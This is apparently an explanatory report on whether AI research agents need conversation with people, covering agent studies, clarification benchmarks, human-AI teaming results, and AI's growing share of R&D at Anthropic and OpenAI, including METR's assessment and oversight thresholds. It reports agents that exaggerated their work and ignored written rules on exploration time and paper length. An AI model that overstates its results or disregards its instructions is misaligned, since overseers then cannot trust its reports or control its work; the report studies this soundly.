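Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without using an automatic score. They took research questions from two papers that were not yet public and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each one in a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chips and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

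The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and prose they could barely follow.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. People stepped in three times, to repair a fault in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing.

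The agents went wrong in choosing what to do next. They began with ideas that resembled the original authors' early approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Each time, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, although they had time to start again.

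Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but ran weak experiments and produced nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

This is a small study with some risk of bias. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, so it is less likely that prejudice alone explains the rejections.

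### How far the pattern holds

Agents seem to do better where a score replaces human judgement, but the Epoch AI study does not fully fit this pattern, because its agents had a score and still failed. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in Prime Intellect's race, while its method in Epoch AI's test brought no improvement. Although the two tests measure different things, the difference in results is large enough to matter.

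One likely reason is that the race rewards small steps. An agent can change one setting, keep the change if the score improves slightly, and try another. SDPO is a single idea that helps only once most of it is working. Even with an accurate score, an agent can get stuck at a result that no small change improves, just as Hall's climber in fog gets stuck on the nearest hill despite an accurate altimeter. Agents also need scores quickly. Karpathy's agent got one every five minutes, while an agent testing a post-training method has to wait much longer and can make fewer attempts.

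METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, warns that reports of AI contributions to AI research favour successes, which makes the systems look more capable than a fair sample would. A company can announce one improved algorithm without listing the problems on which the same search found nothing. Results vary widely even among tests with fixed rules. Prime Intellect mentions another benchmark based on a similar race, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

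Models have also improved since the two failed studies. As evidence for their account, Kirgis and colleagues cited the finding that leading models did not get better at a complicated board game even after 30 attempts. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three newer models, including Fable 5.2, improve substantially over ten games. But models are still not dependable at open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

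### Missing dialogue or missing ability

A defender of the dialogue requirement could argue that these agents failed because nobody talked to them. The studies provide a partial test of this claim because they show what the agents had but could not use.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents could spend money, rent chips and run any experiment they chose, so lack of permission was not what held them back. Two of the three left much of their budget unspent.

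Lack of knowledge explains at most some of the failures, since Fable 5 did not match SDPO even when it had the whole paper. But papers leave things out, and Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after a few bad results. Someone who had made the method work might have recognised the fault at once, just as a visitor from a working laboratory could see that a laser's wire was too long. A short conversation with such a person might have helped this agent more than another thousand hours of chip time.

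There is a stronger case that the agents lacked judgement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received the right criticisms from AI reviewers, but the serious ones were listed with many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A human expert could have told them which criticism was fatal, but it is less clear that the agents would have acted on this advice. They had ignored written rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. When people asked them to write more clearly, they rewrote the papers, but the reviewers still found the prose obscure. Repeated reminders might work better than rules that an agent reads once and loses track of over several days, which would modestly favour dialogue.

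Other evidence suggests that the results depend on the agents' ability. In early trials, Kirgis and colleagues found that the model wrote better papers on the same projects when its step-by-step reasoning was turned on, with no added conversation. In Prime Intellect's race, the best model closed 82% of the gap and one of the weakest closed 7%. All the models were banned from asking for help, so a lack of dialogue cannot explain the difference, though they might all have done better with a human partner.

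### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test this by extending Kirgis and colleagues' method. They would give one model the same unpublished question many times, keeping the budget fixed and varying the kind of help it gets.

| Help for the agent | What an improvement over working alone would suggest |
|---|---|
| The experts' notes, including their failed attempts | The agent lacked knowledge that people can write down |
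| An expert who answers factual questions | It lacked knowledge that the notes left out |
| An expert who comments on plans and results | It lacked judgement about what to do next |
| Another AI that answers and comments on the same schedule | It needed feedback, but not from a person |

If expert comments helped a great deal and the other AI's comments did not, the result would support the claim that dialogue is necessary, at least for this model and this kind of research. If nothing helped, the agent probably lacked the ability to use what it was told. The agent could also be compared with capable human researchers who are new to the problem and work from the same instructions without talking to the experts. If they succeeded, the question must not have required dialogue, and the agent must have failed because it lacked some ability that they had.

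The experts' answers would need limits, or an expert might end up doing the research through the agent. The graders should not know which papers came from which group. The experiment would also need many runs, because results vary a lot by chance. In Prime Intellect's race, two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps apart, which is 8% of the gap between the starting program and the human record.

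*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests on a small scale how much agents gain from feedback. An agent has to produce work that satisfies a judge, another AI, whose standards it can learn only by submitting attempts and seeing their scores. The researchers vary how many scores the agent can get. If its work keeps improving as the limit rises, too little feedback was holding it back; once the work stops improving, the agent has learned all it can from scores. Leading models generally improved when allowed more scores, though they did not use all of them. Fable 5 was the best when scores were scarce, but it gained nothing from the largest allowance and ended up level with the older Opus 4.6. Because the judge doesn't explain its scores, the study tests the effect of feedback but not of conversation.

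Researchers have also begun to run randomised experiments in which people work with AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people one of two AI models to use on the same programming problem. Comparing the two groups shows how much a better model helps a person. To measure how much a person helps the model, METR would need another group in which the AI worked alone.

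## Does conversation with people improve an AI's work?

Conversation greatly improves an AI's work when people know something the AI needs and cannot find out for itself, especially what they want. Advice about how to do the work helps less consistently, and the strongest models seem to need it less than earlier models did. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that give the same AI a task with and without someone to talk to.

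An engineer can tell an AI what people want, such as a model that is cheaper to run, or how to do the work, such as by warning that a new training method becomes unstable at a certain setting.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested coding agents on 500 real software bugs from SWE-bench. They had a language model, GPT-4o, shorten each bug report so that it left out much of the detail. The agents then worked under three conditions:

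- **Full:** the agent had the original report and could not ask questions.
- **Hidden:** it had only the short report and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** it had the short report and had to question a user, played by GPT-4o, who had the original report and knew which files needed changing.

Every model fixed more bugs (up to 74% more) when it asked questions than when it had only the short report. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs after asking questions as it did with the full report. The figure for the older Llama 3.1 was 54%.

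The agents were much worse at knowing when to ask. In a second experiment, each agent received either the full report or the short one, and the right choice was to ask only about the short one. An agent that never asked would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 74% of cases when it was told it could ask questions, and in 89% when it was told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing bugs, never asked.

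The "user" was a language model reading from a text, so the experiment measures the value of the missing information, not the value of a human partner. An agent with access to the original report would not have needed to talk to anyone.

### Stronger models and the decision to ask

Newer models still ask too few questions. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues had experts hide three to five essential facts in each of 300 database and software tasks. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the hidden facts.

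*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Agents could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but only before they started building. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed every test on 67% of the tasks. Two cheaper models also did the tasks without a client and with complete requirements. The table shows how often agents succeeded in the two studies.

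| Task and model | Facts missing, nobody to ask | Facts missing, questions allowed | All facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance jobs, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Freelance jobs, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 39% | 91% |
| Software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 9% | 69% |

Talking to the client raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 6 to 49, about 62% of the way to the 75 it scored with complete written requirements. Complete written requirements led to higher scores than conversation in every row of the table, so a sufficiently detailed instruction could replace the dialogue in these tasks.

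Such an instruction is hard to write because some questions arise only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the hidden facts in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the task description. Clients also add requirements as they go. In the real conversations behind the freelance tasks, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. These findings are good evidence for one premise of the dialogue requirement, that people and AI systems can't foresee everything that will matter.

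However, both studies overstate how much agents depend on asking. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost always failed without help, and the freelance tests required exact inputs and outputs that the first request didn't specify. Training can also improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

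### Working with real people

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) replaced the simulated user with 99 real people. In 150 sessions, a person and an agent running GPT-4o planned a trip, analysed a table of data or wrote the related-work section of a research paper. Both could edit the same document and send messages at any time. Users then compared the results with those of an agent that had worked alone.

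| Task | How often users preferred the joint result |
|---|---|
| Travel plan | 86% |
| Data analysis | 74% |
| Review of earlier work | 66% |

Much of what people contributed was information about what they wanted. An agent can't deduce which cities a traveller would like to see, however good it is at planning. In the data analysis, the agent did most of the coding while people thought of new questions to ask. The agent needed more advice on how to do the job when it reviewed earlier work. Users had strong opinions about how to organise the papers, often had to guide the agent step by step, and were least satisfied with this task. The differences between tasks are uncertain because there were only 50 sessions per task. People may also favour a result they helped to make.

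Conversation sometimes hindered the work. In a simulated version with a 30-step limit, most collaborating agents finished less often than agents working alone. In the worst case, the share of travel plans completed fell from 99% to 68%. Some agents ignored messages or kept repeating an action. In the sessions with real people, Shao and colleagues found communication failures 65% of the time.

Those were 2024 models, but the problem persists in newer ones, which can be good at a task and still collaborate poorly. *RealCLI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.5% for completing computer tasks, but 8.5% when the score also accounted for how well it collaborated.

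### When the AI is better than its partner

A human partner can even make the result worse. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared each human-AI pair with whichever member did better alone, using a measure called Hedges' *g*. Leaving aside a small correction, it is:

g = (pair's average score − better member's average score alone) / standard deviation of the scores

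On average, the human-AI pairs performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than their better member alone. That would be 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The pairs still did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pairs of a person and an AI outperformed their better member by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but underperformed it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If the same pattern held for designing AI systems, human help would make the results worse once the AI was the better designer.

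There is good reason to doubt that it would hold. Most of these experiments involved simple systems that classified cases, often to help a person who made the final decision. A person who overrules good advice will do worse than if they had followed it. But an AI designing a training method can ask an engineer one question and then decide for itself what to do with the answer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is closer to how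 an engineer and a coding agent work together.

Some studies find that both people and AI benefit from working together. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered more questions correctly with a person than alone. People also did better with GPT-4o than alone on questions that it could not solve by itself, so they were not merely copying its answers.

A capable AI may also be right to involve people less. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a model and a person in a maze and let the model decide which of them would move. When the person had no shorter route, the three models that could reliably solve the maze almost always chose to move themselves. When the person had a shorter route, these models gave them the first move about 80% of the time. The weakest model showed no such pattern. The experiment was small, and the only human players were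 four of the researchers, but it shows why an AI that asks fewer questions need not be collaborating less well.

### Advice during AI research

Fewer experiments test whether conversation improves AI research itself. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked an agent running Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other AI agents. A good benchmark is hard, so low scores from the models that attempt it are a good sign, provided that its questions are valid. AI judges checked the validity of the questions.

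The table shows two models' scores on the resulting benchmarks. Under human direction, the agent built a test of whether an AI can tell if researchers have answered a reviewer's criticism, but it chose its own subject when it worked without that direction.

| Human help at the start | Muse Spark's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84 | 83 |
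| Detailed instructions and a selection of sources | 44 | 66 |

Detailed advice helped a lot, but it came in a single instruction before the work began, so this is not evidence for continual dialogue. In a separate experiment, the Meta researchers stopped a project after five rounds, then continued it both with and without further expert advice. The version with advice produced the harder benchmark. These results come from very few runs, and the researchers expect the pattern to change as models improve.

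Other 2026 projects also show occasional gains from advice. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes an agent that had stalled at 23.33% while trying to improve a model's score in a mathematics contest. After one piece of expert guidance, the score rose to 26.67% in less than two hours, while the score in a run without the guidance did not change. The contest has only 30 questions, so the gain is one more correct answer.

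*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a case in which a research agent's paper scored 8.0 with human input at the point where the experiments were going wrong, and 4.0 without any. But *PaperClaw* (2026) reports that two papers on different topics, one written with continuous human feedback and one without, both scored 7.0, while a third, from an agent that had stalled before getting any results, scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that human guidance mainly rescues the weakest runs.

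*Pando* (2026) includes an unusually detailed log of what people told a research agent. They gave it 22 inputs in 25.5 hours, and none pointed to any of its nine breakthroughs. Several inputs only restarted the agent after interruptions. The most useful advice was to try more radical approaches, which ended a long run of minor adjustments. The agent thought of the successful approach itself. People also rewrote the testing software to run five times faster.

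That advice to be bolder might have helped the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which gave up on promising ideas after small, weak experiments. A person can give it in a few seconds, and perhaps another AI could give it too.

### Two discoveries in November 2026

Some AI systems have needed little advice on a hard problem in mathematics. One such problem involves the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining towns. For decades, researchers had wanted a method that finds one without relying on random choices and runs in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method came very close to linear time.

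Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that achieves it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then verified and simplified the result and clarified the explanation.

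The other discovery is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. If the polynomial has degree d and its values have variance v, the conjecture states that:

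the largest influence of any bit ≥ a fixed power of v/d

This must hold for any number of bits. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) explains that it ran its research system with an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Experts in the field then studied the proof and wrote a shorter explanation for other people. As with the spanning trees, much of the human work came after the discovery.

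In both cases the AI started with an exact statement of what people wanted, unlike an AI that is asked for a "better" model. The AI systems also drew on ideas that people had published. Neither case was a controlled experiment. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he does not know how much PSI's own research system contributed compared with the model.

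Still, AI systems' need for human help has fallen quickly. When Aaronson worked with GPT-5 in September 2025, he had to point out its mistakes over several rounds, "much like interacting with a grad student or colleague" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought it could help a person who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper. Fourteen months later, AI systems were solving famous problems in his field with much less help.

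### Which kind of conversation shrinks?

Advice on how to do the work has also become less useful to coding agents. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, some agents asked the user which files to change, although they could have worked this out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of the bugs when it had this information and 38% when it did not. For its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%, so the advantage fell from 22 percentage points to 6. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of bugs may have differed in difficulty.

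The Meta experiment is the main evidence on the other side, since its agent gained a great deal from detailed advice on how to build a benchmark. But in giving some of that advice, people were also deciding what they wanted. A one-sentence request can name the ability to test without saying what would make the test fair or useful. Similarly, a request for a model that gives wiser advice doesn't say how to measure wisdom. Choosing that measure determines what the engineers will get, even though it looks like a technical decision. Conversation about such choices may decline more slowly than conversation about unstable training runs.

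Better models still need to learn what people want, but they can learn it with fewer questions. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per bug, mostly about things only the user would know. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and learned only slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4. An AI can also ask for most of the requirements before it starts, although it would still have to ask later about choices nobody had foreseen.

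## What do people still do when an AI company builds its next model?

People at the leading AI companies still choose what to work on, judge which results are worth pursuing, and decide whether a model goes ahead. AI agents write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it shows what people do but not whether the work would fail without them.

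### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

A 45-fold rise in code doesn't mean that research went 45 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has considered what happens if coding speeds up and the rest of the work does not. Suppose that an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and reading results, and that every piece of code needs its share of this other work. If coding took no time, the engineer could spend the whole week on the other work and get through twice as much of it, so the amount of code would only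 double. A 45-fold rise therefore means that AI also speeds up the other work, or that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI R&D is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI collaborated on over 90% of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). If that 90% includes the work Claude led, people led roughly two thirds of all the research with AI collaborating.

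Claude had a larger role in leading the work than it would have had as a collaborator, but it led under human supervision, so a person could still have set the goal, watched the work and rejected the result. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models accepted the agents' accounts of their work without checking them, the ratings would reflect any exaggeration, and Epoch AI's agents exaggerated a good deal.

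The agents' share can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team completes 100 pieces of research a month, and agents then lead another 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted. The agents' share is then 35/135, or 26%, though people still do the original 100.

Anthropic separately measures supervision, meaning its ability to oversee what agents do on its systems and to intervene. This supervision takes much less talk than continual dialogue, because a person can watch or stop an agent without telling it anything. The company plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations check its safety practices and monitor these figures.

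### Agents' working time at OpenAI

OpenAI's closest equivalent is a measure of how long its agents run. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the people's working time. OpenAI also reports that the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agents a day, while the heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 worth.

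OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still has to give the intern its research question. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

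Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That is hard to compare with any of these figures because it measures the benefit of one discovery, not how much of DeepMind's other research is done by AI.

### How long an agent can go without a message

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the longest task the model can complete on its own at a set success rate. Task length is measured by the time a person would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that the horizon has recently been doubling about every four months. Anthropic quotes METR's estimate for the much newer Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure without new tasks.

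These hours are how long the work would take a person, and the agent may need far fewer. A time horizon also measures the length of task an agent can finish without help, but in practice engineers may not leave it alone for that long. At OpenAI, people often stepped in during the longer tasks.

An agent can also go a long time without a message because its user is busy with other agents. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to 1, agents do nearly 25 hours of work for each eight-hour day a researcher works. If the researcher sent a message every 15 minutes, or 32 a day, the agents would do about 47 minutes of work per message. If the researcher had only one agent, it would get a message every 15 minutes. So the amount of work per message can triple even if the agents are no better at working alone.

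A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

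That last finding complicates the case for continual dialogue. People's knowledge clearly helped, but those who knew the most needed to give fewer instructions for the same amount of work. An expert can probably say in one message what a beginner works out over several. However, the sessions cover many occupations, and designing a training method may need more discussion than most of those tasks.

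### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More code and more agent time matter for an intelligence explosion only if they make the models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to find out whether they do.

METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free of charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received:

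- data on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from text) and on reinforcement learning
- the computing power used for training in each area
- test scores of models that Anthropic had not released
- the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
- forecasts for a future model

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

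METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, and METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

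| How METR calculated it | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The scores of unreleased internal models make it hard to argue that there was one jump, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

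METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing parts include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit and its analysis of bottlenecks.

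The missing analysis of bottlenecks matters most for the dialogue requirement. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the time engineers need to talk, review and approve were about to limit progress, we might expect METR to have noticed. But the public can't see which human steps METR examined, or how close any of them was to becoming a bottleneck.

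According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers. Fully autonomous AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers see "signs of life". This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 26%, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading the most important parts.

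### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better methods. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes this argument, treating a model's capability as the product of the two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

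Suppose training compute doubles every year, and better methods also double what each unit of compute achieves every year. That makes two doublings a year. A company that wants to progress twice as fast needs four. If compute still doubles only once a year, better methods must provide the other three doublings, so research on methods has to go three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

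Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important:

pace of new methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, and they run out of them sooner when they work faster. Cotra therefore estimates that the speed-up needed today is perhaps tenfold, with a wide margin of error.

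Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but people are bad at estimating such speed-ups. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and question framing, and partly because METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. The researcher in this comparison still chooses and judges. So people could remain indispensable even with a very large speed-up, provided that AI also makes their share of the work much quicker.

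### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra explains, the company meets it under two conditions:

1. It observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating this work, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

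In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less definite in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), giving a central estimate just below a factor of two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

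On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a document judging that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both judgements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

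Both conditions in the announcement are about the pace of progress and its cause, so the announcement doesn't mean that Claude can now improve itself. A company could meet them even if its engineers talked to their agents all day, and agents that worked entirely alone might be too slow to meet them.

### The work that remains

The remaining human work includes all three kinds of dependence, and only some of it requires anyone to talk with the AI.

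| What people do | What the AI depends on them for | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Say what they want from a model or an experiment | Knowledge | An instruction, and sometimes answers to questions |
| Help an agent that has gone wrong | Knowledge or judgement | Messages during the task |
| Choose which ideas and results to follow up | Judgement | Possibly nothing until the next instruction |
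| Review code | Judgement | Comments, or simple acceptance |
| Decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model | Permission | A yes or a no |

Of the reasons researchers ask people for help, needing to know how things work inside the company seems to be declining fastest. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where requests have risen to make up for the drop. Employees there say agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Much of the know-how involved consists of undocumented quirks, which might once have made it seem safe from automation.

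AI has taken over judgement more slowly. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become a constraint at Anthropic, as one would expect if agents write code much faster than people can read it. OpenAI expects more generally that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

AI also seems to be improving at judgement. Anthropic tested how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, but a few, such as whether to abandon a line of work, matter far more than the rest. An average can hide failures at these important choices, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed largely by dropping good ideas too early.

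People still give or withhold permission, which takes very few words. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, and it required researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. In the work OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week. The decision held back work on Astra, but increased allocation to other models made up for about 85% of the fall.

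Much of the conversation at these companies is also between people. Engineers may argue for a week about which training method to try, then send an agent a single paragraph. The dialogue requirement concerns only exchanges with the AI, so this would count as human judgement followed by one instruction.

### Choice and need

None of these figures measures how much of the human work is necessary. When an engineer interrupts an agent, it counts as one intervention whether the engineer prevented a failure, saved the agent ten minutes, or changed their mind about what they wanted.

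Researchers tend to delegate the tasks they expect agents to do well, so a high success rate may overstate how well agents could do the whole job. But researchers may also keep work that an agent could do, because they enjoy it or haven't tried delegating it since the last model came out.

Some companies also want people to stay involved whether or not the research needs them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the main challenge in automating AI research is doing it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". Kahn quotes this along with Pachocki's view that confidence in safety has to limit how fast companies scale up their systems. If OpenAI follows this policy, people will still work there after the research no longer needs them.

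The controlled experiments on agents working alone come closer to an answer, but they use artificial projects. A company could learn more from its own agents' work by taking tasks where failure would do little harm, withholding human replies on a random sample of them, and comparing the results with similar tasks where people answered as usual. This would measure how much the agents need people's knowledge and judgement. It would not measure their need for permission, because an agent that goes ahead without approval has broken a rule even if the work turns out well.

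## Must an AI win people's confidence before its design is built?

As long as people control the chips, an AI needs their consent to get its design built, but it does not always have to persuade them through conversation. Engineers can also rely on tests, a computer-checked proof, or the performance of the AI's earlier designs. These often justify confidence better than conversation does.

### Consent depends on institutions

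Suppose a company lets its AI start any training run that costs less than $10,000, but requires a director's signature for anything more expensive. The AI can try a new training method on a small model without asking anyone, but it needs the director's signature to train a full-sized one. If the company raised the limit to $10 million, the AI would need far fewer signatures, even though the AI and its method were the same. A more intelligent AI would face the same limit until the company changed it.

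Who has to consent also depends on what the company plans to do with the model. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers conducted in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One reason, raised in ten interviews, was that chips serving customers are not available for research. A successor kept for internal use has to satisfy the company's managers but not its customers. Governments might still demand a say, a possibility raised in seven interviews. One researcher at a leading company predicted that "the FBI would raid them".

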